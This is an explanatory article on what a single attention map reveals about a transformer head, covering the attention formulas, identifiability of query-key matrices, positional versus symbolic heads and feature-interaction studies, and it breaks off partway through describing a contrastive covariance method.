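# What an attention map for one input shows about a transformer's general behaviour

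## How a transformer computes an attention map

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, by repeatedly moving information between positions in the sequence. Components called attention heads move this information. For each input, every head computes an attention map, a table of numbers between 0 and 1 that give the share of information each position takes from each of the others.

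Researchers have published attention maps since the transformer was introduced. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) presented the architecture for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* and included some example maps in an appendix. They concluded that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks", inferring a lasting property of the trained model from maps of particular sentences. How far such an inference holds depends on how the model computes the numbers in a map.

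### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model's tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then replaces each token with a learned vector, called its embedding. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into square patches, flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and multiplies that list by a learned matrix. This gives one vector per patch, which the transformer processes as it would a text token's embedding. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, gives 196 patches. The model adds one artificial token, whose final vector is used to classify the image.

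The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, with several heads working in parallel, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its result to the existing vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. The residual stream vector x_i at position i is therefore the embedding of token i plus everything the layers so far have added there. In a language model, x_i after the last layer determines the prediction of the next token.

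Many models also rescale the vector before each part of a layer, a step called layer normalisation. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their formulas because they can merge it into the neighbouring matrices, up to a varying scale factor. In the formulas below, x_i is the vector the head receives after any such rescaling.

### From vectors to attention weights

A head has four learned matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. It multiplies the residual stream vector x_i at each position i by the first three to get three shorter vectors: a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i. The names come from databases, where a query retrieves the value stored under the matching key. In attention, a query can match many keys to different degrees. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues, 2026) describes each position as comparing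 its query with all the keys and taking a weighted average of the values.

The comparison is a dot product. The attention score for query position i and key position j is

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d = x_i^T M x_j / √d, where M = W_Q^T W_K.

Here d is the number of entries in a query or key, which is usually much smaller than the number of entries in x_i. For example, the base version of the Vision Transformer has residual stream vectors with 768 entries and 12 heads, whose queries and keys have 64 entries each. M is the query-key matrix. Software never computes this product explicitly, since that would waste computation, but the score depends on W_Q and W_K only through M, so different query and key matrices can give the same map.

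Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by √d to keep them in a workable range. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and dividing by √d brings the variance back to 1. Without the division, the scores for long vectors would spread far apart. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the next step, the softmax, would then respond so little to small changes in the scores that training would slow down.

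The softmax turns the scores of one query position into attention weights:

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_l exp(s_il),

where l runs over all the positions that position i may attend to. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so a position can gain weight only if others lose it. To "attend" to a position means no more than to give it a large weight in this sense. The head then averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by W_O and adds the result to x_i. The attention map contains the weights α_ij and leaves the values out.

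### A row worked through

For example, a head with d = 2 might process three tokens, with a query of (2, 0) at the third position and keys of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) at the three positions. The dot products are 2, 0 and 1. Dividing them by √2 gives scores of about 1.414, 0 and 0.707, and their exponentials are about 4.113, 1 and 2.028, which sum to 7.141. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives attention weights of about 0.576, 0.140 and 0.284. Without the division by √2, the weights would be about 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245, with more of the weight on the best match.

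These three numbers are one row of the map. The rows above it belong to the first and second positions, and in a language model they are shorter. A model that learns to predict the next token must not use later tokens, because they contain the answer. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this with a causal mask: they set the score of every later position to minus infinity, and the exponential turns that into a weight of exactly zero. The first position can then attend only to itself. If the query at the second position is (0, 2), the full map is:

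| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Query 2 | 0.196 | 0.804 | 0 |
| Query 3 | 0.576 | 0.140 | 0.284 |

A fourth token would add a fourth row and leave these three unchanged. This lets chat systems store the keys and values of a conversation and compute new ones only for new tokens. The Vision Transformer and BERT, a language model that Google trained to fill in missing words, have no causal mask, so every position can attend in both directions and a new token changes every row.

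A heatmap is this table with shading in place of numbers. The third row would have a dark cell on the left, a pale one in the middle and an intermediate one on the right. The other common picture is a line diagram, which shows the tokens in both a left and a right column. BertViz, a tool released in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019), draws lines from the attending tokens on the left to the attended tokens on the right, with heavier lines for larger weights. The third token would have three lines, the heaviest going to the first token. For images, *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that lays a single row over the picture. The user selects one patch, and the shading of the others shows the selected patch's attention weights. Pictures can also omit information that the table has. For instance, one of AttentionViz's image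 displays draws only connections with a weight above 0.1.

Each attention head produces its own map. GPT-2 small, a much-studied language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 maps for each input. Anyone who shows a single map has chosen it from these 144. For a 20-token sentence, the maps contain 30,240 weights in total, excluding the zeros from the mask.

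### How position enters

The score formula ignores the order of the tokens. Two identical vectors at different positions would receive identical scores, so the model needs another way to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Vaswani and colleagues added a different pattern of sines and cosines to the embedding at each position. Dosovitskiy and colleagues instead added a learned vector for each position. Both methods make the position part of x_i and leave the formula unchanged.

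Most current models handle position inside the head. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, describe rotary position encoding as a core component of modern transformers for language, vision and 3D data. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, write out how it works. The head cuts each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair has its own speed. In the standard setting the fastest turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about a ten-thousandth of that. When the head takes the dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key, the two rotations cancel except for their difference, and the score becomes

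s_ij = x_i^T W_Q^T R^(j−i) W_K x_j / √d,

where R is the rotation for a single step. The score now depends on the distance between the tokens as well as on their content, as if the head had a separate query-key matrix for every distance, all built from the same W_Q and W_K.

Rotation can change the weights a lot. In the three-key example, the query and each key are a single pair of numbers. If the pair turns by one radian per token, the dot products change from 2, 0 and 1 to about −0.83, 1.68 and 1, and the weights change from 0.576, 0.140 and 0.284 to 0.095, 0.560 and 0.345. The largest weight moves from the first position to the second, although the unrotated query and keys are unchanged.

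### What stays fixed and what the model computes afresh

Training sets the matrices, which then stay the same for every input. The model computes new queries, keys, scores and attention weights for each input. If, in the example without rotation, another word with key (1, 0) takes the second place, the third row becomes 0.401, 0.401 and 0.198. The first position's weight falls by almost a third, though neither its key nor the query has changed, because the second position now has an equal score.

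After the first layer, attention scores depend on more of the input. In the first layer, x_j contains only the embedding of token j and perhaps its position, so two given tokens at two given positions always have the same score in a given head, regardless of the surrounding tokens. Elhage and colleagues stress that the query-key matrix of a second-layer head acts on the residual stream after the first layer has written to it. By then, the vector at one position can hold information from many others, so the same word at the same position can have different keys in two sentences. In a map from a high layer, a heavy line to the word "bank" represents attention to the vector at that position, which may contain a good deal of information about a river mentioned earlier.

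In grouped-query attention, which Serret and colleagues call "all but ubiquitous" in modern open models, several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, but each has its own query matrix. The heads still produce separate maps because their queries differ.

### Claims that go beyond one input

An attention map is a complete record of one head's attention weights on one input. These weights change with the input, unlike the learned numbers in the model's matrices, which are also called weights but are fixed. Model-wide claims in the literature are about three different objects, all more general than a single map.

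A claim about a transformer can concern its learned weights. Elhage and colleagues studied a small transformer with a single attention layer of 12 heads and no feed-forward part. For each head, they multiplied the relevant weight matrices into one large matrix that gives the effect of attending to any token on the prediction of every possible next token. Based on the eigenvalues of these matrices, they reported that 10 of the 12 heads copy, meaning that attending to a token tends to make the model predict that same token. They needed no input text for this analysis. They warned that positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but don't prove it.

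Other claims are about a head's attention over a stated distribution of inputs. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, ran GPT-2 small on 10,000 sentences from English Wikipedia and added up each head's attention to each part of speech. In one head of layer 9, nouns received 43% of the attention, compared with a mean of 21% over all heads. Both figures exclude attention to the first token of the sentence. The same head might behave differently on text unlike encyclopaedia prose, such as code or dialogue.

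The third object is the model's outputs over a distribution of inputs. Vig and Belinkov cite a claim of this kind from work by Voita, Michel and their respective colleagues, that individual attention heads may have little impact on a model's overall performance. This could be true wherever those heads attend. For example, a head could favour nouns in every sentence of Wikipedia, and the model might predict the next word just as well without it. A claim about each of the three objects therefore needs its own evidence.

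### Features, ablation and patching

Some of that evidence comes from breaking residual stream vectors into parts. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that stands for a recognisable property of the input, such as "this text is in French". Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. People or programs then label the directions by inspecting the inputs on which they are active, and these labels can be wrong.

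Ablation tests whether a component matters. The experimenter removes a head's activation, usually by replacing it with zeros or its average over many inputs, then runs the rest of the model and measures how much the output changes.

Patching replaces an activation with one from a different input. For example, one can run a model on "The capital of France is" and on "The capital of Italy is", copy one head's output from the second run into the first, and check whether the prediction moves from Paris towards Rome. Elhage and colleagues describe a related procedure that stores all the attention maps from a first run and holds them fixed during a second, so that only the values can change. An ablation or a patch on one input establishes an effect on that input, so a claim about the model's outputs in general requires repeating the experiment over a sample from the relevant distribution.

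## What one map says about the learned query and key matrices

A head's query-key matrix M and the residual stream vectors determine its attention map. Recovering M from the map is harder, because the softmax discards part of the information in the scores and, on a short input, many different matrices give exactly the same scores.

### From weights back to scores

All the weights in a row have the same denominator, which cancels in the ratio of two weights. Taking the logarithm of that ratio gives

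log α_ij − log α_ik = s_ij − s_ik = x_i^T M (x_j − x_k) / √d.

Row i of a map contains no information about M beyond these differences. In the third row of the three-key example, the original scores were 1.414, 0 and 0.707. The logarithm of 0.576/0.140 is about 1.414 and the logarithm of 0.576/0.284 is about 0.707, which match the differences between the first score and the other two. Adding 100 to every score would have given the same row. A large weight therefore means that a key matches the query better than the other available keys do, but the match may still be poor, since the weights must sum to 1 even if no key matches well.

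Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, a study of small transformers that classify three-dimensional shapes from sets of points. They prove that rotating a shape leaves a head's map unchanged exactly when it preserves the score differences within every row, even if the scores themselves change.

The ratio of two weights is also more stable than either weight. When another word replaced the second word in the example, the first position's weight fell, but its ratio to the third position's weight stayed at 2.03 because the query and those two keys had not changed.

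A darker cell in a heatmap means a higher score only in comparison with other cells in the same row. The largest weight in the second row of the example is 0.804 and the largest in the third row is 0.576, but both come from a score of 1.414. The weight in the second row is larger because it is shared among fewer keys.

Rounding removes more information. A cell printed as 0.00 could be any weight below 0.005, so it only bounds the score difference. Zeros from a causal mask give no information about M, because the mask produces them whatever the matrices are.

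### Different queries and keys with the same map

Even a reader who knew every score exactly could not recover the queries and keys. Adding the same vector v to every key changes every score in row i by the same amount, q_i · v / √d, which the softmax cancels. For example, adding (3, −1) to the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) gives (4, −1), (3, 0) and (3.5, −0.5). The dot products with the query (2, 0) change from 2, 0 and 1 to 8, 6 and 7, but the weights are still 0.576, 0.140 and 0.284. GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector to its keys, which has no effect on any of its maps for the same reason.

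Multiplying all queries by a number c and all keys by 1/c also leaves the attention map unchanged. With c = 10, the query becomes (20, 0) and the keys become (0.1, 0), (0, 0.1) and (0.05, 0.05). The dot products are still 2, 0 and 1. Yeh and colleagues use both transformations in AttentionViz to make plots of queries and keys easier to read.

Scaling is a special case of a much larger freedom. Let Λ be any invertible matrix with d rows and d columns. Replacing W_Q with ΛW_Q and W_K with (Λ^T)^(−1) W_K leaves M unchanged, since

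(ΛW_Q)^T (Λ^T)^(−1) W_K = W_Q^T Λ^T (Λ^T)^(−1) W_K = W_Q^T W_K.

This is a change of basis for the queries together with a compensating change for the keys. In the example, one such change turns the query (2, 0) into (2, 2) and the keys into (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, 0.5). The dot products are still 2, 0 and 1, but the angles change. The query and the first key used to point in the same direction and are now 45 degrees apart. The angle between the first and third keys has grown from 45 to 90 degrees.

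Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that angles and lengths of queries and keys are not properties of the function a model computes. Two models could give identical outputs on every input even if two tokens have similar keys in one model and dissimilar keys in the other. A statement such as "this head gives nouns similar keys" therefore needs a convention for choosing the basis, but a statement about M does not.

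M is also about as much as anyone could recover of the query and key matrices from a layer's behaviour. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem from 2025 about attention layers without rotary position encoding. If two such layers compute the same function on all inputs, their matrices differ only by the order of the heads and by changes of basis within each head, one for the queries and keys and another for the values and outputs. The theorem requires that the matrices have full rank and that no two heads in a layer have the same query-key matrix, which is true of almost all possible parameter settings. The behaviour of such a layer on every input therefore determines each head's M, but a map covers only one input.

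Grouped-query attention slightly reduces the freedom to change the basis of the query and key matrices. According to *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026), heads that share a key matrix must also share the same change of basis, because a change made for only one head would alter the other heads' scores.

### Counting the unknowns

The gap between a map and M is large even by a simple count. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream vectors have 768 entries and each query or key has 64. W_Q and W_K therefore contain 2 × 64 × 768 = 98,304 numbers. Changes of basis account for 64 × 64 = 4,096 of these, which leaves

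64 × (1,536 − 64) = 94,208

free parameters in M. This agrees with the general formula for matrices of limited rank in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (2024). (The rank of M is at most 64 because M is a product of two matrices that pass through a 64-dimensional space.)

A causal map of 10 tokens has far fewer free numbers. Row i has i weights that sum to 1, so i − 1 of them are free, and the total is 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45. A text would need at least 435 tokens for its map to have more free numbers than the 94,208 in M. The base Vision Transformer has heads of the same size, and its unmasked map of 197 tokens has 197 × 196 = 38,612 free numbers, less than half as many as M.

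The count suggests that many matrices fit a short map, and they are easy to construct. Ten residual stream vectors span at most 10 of the 768 dimensions. Let u be a vector at right angles to all ten, and let a be any list of 64 numbers. Replacing W_Q with W_Q + a u^T changes the query of token i by a(u · x_i), which is zero for all ten tokens, so the queries, scores and map stay the same. If a token in another text has a vector that is not a linear combination of the ten, we can choose u to have a non-zero dot product with it, and then choose a to give that token any query. The original and altered heads then have identical maps on the first text but can attend to quite different positions on the second.

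Attention maps that agree over many inputs can also fail to determine M. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained a transformer on 3D shapes from ten categories of object, with 16 rotated copies of each shape, and found that its attention maps on new shapes barely changed under rotation. Their lemma shows that M can still favour some directions over others, as long as the score differences come out the same for the points and rotations in question. M therefore doesn't have to be a multiple of the identity matrix, although that would make every score independent of rotation.

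### When the input vectors are known

The count of 45 against 94,208 applies to a short text, and a long one can constrain M strongly. Given the residual stream vectors, each ratio of weights gives one linear equation in the entries of M. Suppose a text has 769 tokens whose differences span all 768 dimensions, followed by 768 tokens whose vectors also span them. Each later token can attend to all the earlier ones, so with exact weights, this single map of 1,537 tokens would determine M completely. GPT-2 small accepts at most 1,024 tokens, which gives too few equations to determine M without also using the limit on its rank.

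Research on recovering models from their outputs on chosen inputs, called queries, supports the same conclusion. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) cites a proof that a learner can recover a model with a single softmax attention head from a number of inputs proportional to the square of the vector length. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that a model with several heads can be recovered, except for the order of the heads, if each head works in its own subspace at right angles to the others. In *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026), a finite set of inputs is enough to identify an attention layer when the learner sees the layer's full output for every token.

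In all these settings the learner knows the input vectors because it chose them, but someone looking at a published attention map usually knows only the words beside the rows and columns. This matters most in higher layers, where the vector at the position of "bank" depends on the rest of the sentence. Results for one layer also don't automatically carry over to a whole model. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) lists the identifiability of deep models with non-linear attention as an open problem.

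Anyone who can compute the residual stream vectors normally also has the model's weights, and can multiply W_Q^T by W_K without a map. *Attend at the Right Resolution* (Raza, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) does this to speed up attention. It approximates each head's M with a lower-rank matrix, uses the approximation to select parts of the text, and measures how much of the full attention the selection captures. For one head, the selection captured 99.2% at rank 8, while another head needed rank 64 to reach 95.1%. Some heads may therefore be much simpler than their parameter count allows. But at a width of 768, even a rank-8 matrix has 12,224 free parameters, far more than 45.

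### Position or content

An explanation can fit a map perfectly and still be wrong about the head. Suppose a query can attend to two positions, which contain the words "red" and "blue". One head gives a score of 2 to whatever is in the first slot and 0 to the other. Another gives 2 to the word "red", wherever it is, and 0 to "blue". A third adds 1 for the first slot and 1 for "red". On "red, blue" all three heads have scores of 2 and 0, which give weights of 0.881 and 0.119. Reversing the words separates them:

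| Rule for the score | Weights on (red, blue) | Weights on (blue, red) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 for the first slot | 0.881, 0.119 | 0.881, 0.119 |
| 2 for "red" | 0.881, 0.119 | 0.119, 0.881 |
| 1 for the first slot and 1 for "red" | 0.881, 0.119 | 0.500, 0.500 |

The log-ratio identity shows where the ambiguity comes from. In the first layer of a model that adds position vectors to the embeddings, and leaving layer normalisation aside, each residual stream vector is a content vector c plus a position vector p. The score difference is then

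x_i^T M (c_red − c_blue) / √d + x_i^T M (p_1 − p_2) / √d.

The map gives only the sum of the two terms, here 2, so any two values that add up to 2 fit it. Swapping the words reverses the sign of the content term and leaves the position term unchanged, so the two maps determine both terms. They don't show which property of "red" raises the score. The head might favour colours at the warm end of the spectrum, or words of three letters, and finding out would take more substitutions. Decomposing the residual stream vectors into features is another way to split the sum.

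Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, turn the swap into a general test. They define a head as acting positionally on an input if rearranging the content leaves each position's score unchanged, and symbolically if each score moves with its content. They prove that a head can do both on the same input only if all its scores are equal, apart from the one at the query's own position. A head can also fall between the two, like the one in the third row of the table.

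They applied the test to Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, using a prompt that lists 256 people and their favourite colours and then asks for one person's colour. They divided the input into blocks, swapped pairs of blocks and compared the attention before and after. Heads in early layers tended to act positionally and heads in late layers symbolically. Symbolic behaviour was most common when the question was about the first block, and the balance gradually shifted towards positional behaviour for people later in the list. A label of "positional" or "symbolic" from one prompt therefore describes only how the head behaves on that prompt.

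In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026), a small transformer learned two puzzles that require it to follow a chain of pointers back through a sequence. Each pointer is a number of steps to jump back in one puzzle and a letter to look for in the other. The model needed both positional and symbolic heads for the number puzzle but only symbolic heads for the letter puzzle, which it could solve on substantially longer sequences. Two heads with the same map on a short sequence may therefore differ in how well they handle a long one.

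### A different matrix for every distance

Rotary position encoding ties position and content together more closely, since it in effect gives the head a separate query-key matrix for each distance j − i:

M_(j−i) = W_Q^T R^(j−i) W_K,

where R is the rotation for a single step. The log-ratio identity becomes

log α_ij − log α_ik = x_i^T (M_(j−i) x_j − M_(k−i) x_k) / √d,

and the difference x_j − x_k no longer appears on its own. Without rotation, two identical residual stream vectors in the same row must have equal weights. With rotation they can have very different ones. Take the query (2, 0) at the third position, give all three positions the key (1, 0), and let the pair turn by one radian per token. The weights are then 0.081, 0.315 and 0.604, where without rotation each would be a third.

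The larger weights on recent tokens in this map depend on the query's content, so they don't show that the head favours recent tokens in general. Turning the query by two radians before the position rotation, with the same keys and rotation speed, reverses the weights to 0.604, 0.315 and 0.081. *LLM Biases* (2026) also finds that when keys and queries have many pairs of entries, rotary encoding can favour some positions over others, but not necessarily the latest or the earliest. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any non-zero query and any chosen distance, some key makes the weight largest at that distance.

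Rotation also removes most of the freedom to change basis, because a change of basis now has to commute with R to leave the scores unchanged. Tran and colleagues show that only changes that turn and stretch each pair of entries separately do this. Queries with 64 entries have 32 pairs, each with one angle and one stretching factor, so the freedom shrinks from 4,096 numbers to 64. Adding a constant vector to every key before the rotation no longer cancels, because its effect on the score varies with distance. Two matrices of GPT-2's size would therefore have 98,240 free parameters under rotary encoding, slightly more than before.

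A map of 10 tokens has 45 free numbers, but they cover the distances between tokens unevenly. Nine cells compare a token with the one just before it, while only one compares tokens nine positions apart. The map therefore gives the least evidence about the longest distances in the text, and none about longer ones.

### Always, can and because

One map is enough to refute some claims. For example, a single row with its largest weight elsewhere refutes the claim that a head always gives its largest weight to the previous token. A map can also refute a proposed matrix M if the residual stream vectors are known and the ratios M predicts don't match the map. Claims about averages are harder to refute this way, because a head that gives nouns an average of 43% of its attention over thousands of sentences may give them very little in one.

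One map can also prove that something is possible. If a verb attends to its subject twelve tokens earlier with a weight of 0.9, the head's trained query and key matrices allow attention over that distance. This holds even if the researcher searched a million sentences to find that one example, though the example wouldn't show how common such cases are.

One map cannot show that a head always follows a pattern, because another head could produce the same map and behave differently on text that contains a suitable new vector. A long map still provides more than one observation. If a head gives the largest weight to the previous token in all 500 rows where more than one token is available, this is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the pattern will probably continue in similar text. But the rows come from one text, in one language and format, and often share words and phrases. They are weaker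 evidence than 500 rows from 500 different texts, and may not predict how the head behaves on a table or a piece of code.

An explanation of why a head attended to a word implies something about what the head would have done with a different input. If it attended to the first word of "red, blue" because that word was "red", then it would attend to the second word of "blue, red". The map for "red, blue" can't show whether this is true, but running the model on "blue, red" can.

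## Why a head attended where it did

Saying that a head attended to a word because the word was "red" singles out one part of the residual stream vector at that position. If we can split the vectors into parts, we can also split the score into terms, because the score formula multiplies out like any other product.

### Splitting a score into interactions

Suppose a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the residual stream vector at position i as

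x_i = Σ_a f_ia φ_a + b + e_i,

where φ_a is the direction of feature a, f_ia is the feature's activation at position i, b is a constant vector and e_i is the error, the part the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Substituting this sum for x_i, and the matching one for x_j, into the score formula gives

s_ij = Σ_a Σ_c f_ia f_jc (φ_a^T M φ_c / √d) + terms containing b or e.

Each term in the double sum is an interaction between a feature at the query position and a feature at the key position. The activations depend on the input, but training fixes the number in brackets. A pair of features that raises the score in one text will therefore also raise it in other texts where both are active. However, layer normalisation rescales the contributions from input to input, and under rotary position encoding M_(j−i) replaces M, so the strength of an interaction depends on the distance between the positions.

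If 50 features are active at each position, the sum has 2,500 terms, not counting those that contain b or e. Leaving aside layer normalisation and rotary encoding, terms that pair a query feature with the constant b on the key side are the same for every position in the row, so they have no effect on the map.

Different sums can also give the same score. Suppose the query and one of the keys both belong to French names, and each residual stream vector has two features with an activation of 1: "name", in the direction (1, 0), and "French", in the direction (0, 1). Both vectors are then (1, 1). In one head, M/√d has 1.5 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In another head, the diagonal is 3 and −1. The query can attend to one other position, which has a score of 0. An English name, with the vector (1, 0), then takes the place of the French one at the key position:

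| | Name with name | French with French | Score and weight, French name | Score and weight, English name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 (0.881) | 1.5 (0.818) |
| Head B | 3 | −1 | 2 (0.881) | 3 (0.953) |

The two heads have the same map for the French name. Replacing that name with an English one lowers the weight in head A and raises it in head B. The two sums are enough to predict both changes.

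The terms also depend on the dictionary of features. A dictionary with a single feature for French names, in the direction (1, 1), would turn both sums into one term of 2. That term would be correct, but you couldn't use it to predict what happens with an English name.

### Aunt Sally and Aunt Mary Sue

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied this expansion to Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic researchers had previously traced how features influence each other while holding all attention weights fixed. On the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", that older method showed that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. For the new method, Kamath and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual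 stream at each layer, identified the heads that carried most of the influence between two positions, and ranked the terms in those heads' scores by size.

One group of heads attended from the first "Sally" to the "Aunt" just before it. The largest interactions were between "first name" features at the query position and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the key position. On a map, this pattern looks like attention to the previous token. Kamath and colleagues left the effect of position for later work, so the titles may be only part of the reason.

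Another group of heads attended from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally". Names in general raised their scores, and the names of aunts and uncles raised them more. To test this, Kamath and colleagues used steering, scaling a feature's activation up or down while the model runs. They scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where these heads computed their scores. The model then stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The test involved about 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When the attention of all the other heads was held fixed, fewer than half as many were enough, probably because other heads otherwise compensate.

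With a longer name, several pairs of features interacted at once. When the text introduced "Aunt Mary Sue" and later reached "Aunt Mary", the model predicted "Sue". "Mary" features at the query position interacted with "token after Mary" features at the key position. Independently, "name of aunt or uncle" features at the two positions interacted with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", were small. The constant vector on the query side also interacted with general name features, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the query is. Kamath and colleagues call even this account a "dramatic oversimplification".

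A one-reason explanation, such as "the head attended to 'Sue' because it followed 'Mary'", would leave out most of this. It would also give a different prediction for a text about a colleague called Mary Sue. Under the fuller explanation, the "Mary" interaction should remain in that text and the aunt interaction should disappear, so the score should fall but not to zero.

Steering can also show that some interactions matter more than others. Given the French for "The opposite of 'small' is", the model predicted "grand". When Kamath and colleagues scaled down "opposite" features on the query side, the model began to predict "petit" and its French synonyms. Scaling down "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect.

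### Correct answers and false statements

In a multiple-choice prompt, the main question is why the model attends to one option and not the others. Kamath and colleagues asked a model in what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered B. The heads responsible had a general tendency to attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and this tendency was stronger when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. They report that the model's answer changed when they scaled this feature down on option B and added it to option A or C.

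This explanation does not show how the model came to treat 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" feature seemed to depend on features for 1945 as the end of the war and for the phrase "end of World War 2" in the question. Kamath and colleagues could not trace the feature's origins further because autoencoder errors obscured the inputs from other positions.

They also asked the model whether a banana is yellow, and it answered "Yes". When they asked about "red" instead, it answered "No". They found that two sets of heads compared the colour word directly with "banana", and found no clear evidence that the model first worked out a banana's colour and then compared it with the stated one, as they had expected. The interaction between "yellow" and "banana" features raised the scores of what they call concordance heads and lowered the scores of discordance heads, while the interaction between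 "red" and "banana" features did the opposite. A discordance head attends to "banana" in the "red" prompt because the colour is wrong, but someone who saw only that map might conclude that the head links colours to the objects they describe.

Kamath and colleagues then steered these heads on the "yellow" prompt by scaling down a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one, only on the query side. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Changing a "No" to a "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than changing a "Yes" to a "No" through the discordance heads. They suggest this may be because a statement has to pass several checks to count as correct, while a single failed check is enough to reject it.

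The same heads reacted to arithmetic. The model accepted 18+5=23 and rejected 18+6=23. At the position of "23", features for numbers separated by intervals of five interacted with the feature for "5" or "6". The interaction with "5" raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, and the one with "6" did the opposite. The model seems to have checked a property that the correct second number must have. Again, there was no clear evidence that it first calculated the sum.

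The same heads handle both fruit and sums, which suggests that they compare features in a general way. In line with this, Kamath and colleagues found that interactions between features through M tend to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads. They don't yet know which other kinds of property these heads can check.

### What a list of interactions leaves out

The expansion explains a score, but not how scores compete in the softmax. If three positions have scores of 4, 2 and 0 and the first score drops to 0, the second position's weight rises from 0.117 to 0.787 with no change in its own interactions. In *HeadVis*, a later Anthropic paper, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out that a head could implement a rule such as "attend to A if present, otherwise B" just by scoring A higher than B. Studying one query and one key at a time would miss such a rule. Kamath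 and colleagues could compute the interactions at every position, including negative ones, but had to search for the important competitors by hand.

One partial remedy is to decompose differences between scores. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) decomposes relative attention, which is a position's score minus the mean of the other scores in the row. In the example, the second position's relative attention is 2 − (4 + 0)/2 = 0 at first and 2 after the change. A position with more than an equal share of the weight always has positive relative attention, but a position with positive relative attention can have less than an equal share. With scores of 5, 3 and 0, the second position has relative attention of 0.5 but a weight of only 0.119, well under a third.

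A short list of interactions may also miss much of the score. Some methods aim to make short lists more faithful. In *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Wynrow and Sharkey (2024) learn separate features for queries and keys, together with a mask that keeps only a few pairs, because they expect most pairs to add only noise. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) turn interactions into readable rules. Each rule describes how a feature earlier in the text and another at the current position together make an output feature more or less likely.

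It is unclear how much of a typical map such lists can reproduce. In *Progress on Attention*, an earlier informal Anthropic update, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to rebuild whole maps from matched pairs, with each query feature interacting with only one key feature. When each feature was a single direction, they struggled to match the original maps with a small number of active features. About a thousand features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and these were for induction, in which a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The "Aunt Sally" prompt is also a case of induction, so induction may be easier to explain with pairs of features than other kinds of attention.

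Kamath and colleagues name each head after what it does on the prompt being studied, and don't generally expect it to have only that role on a broader range of text.

### Finding interactions by contrast

Training sparse autoencoders takes considerable effort, and their errors can hide part of the answer. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, present a method that doesn't need them. The researcher chooses a property in advance, such as the category of an item in a list, and proceeds as follows:

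1. Collect many queries q, each with one key k⁺ that matches the query in this property and one key k⁻ that doesn't. Everything else about the two keys should be the same.
2. Average the matrix q k^T over the matching pairs to get C⁺, and over the non-matching pairs to get C⁻.
3. Subtract one average from the other: ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻.
4. Compute the singular value decomposition of ΔC. This writes a matrix as a sum of components, each with a direction on the query side, a direction on the key side and a strength, called the singular value.
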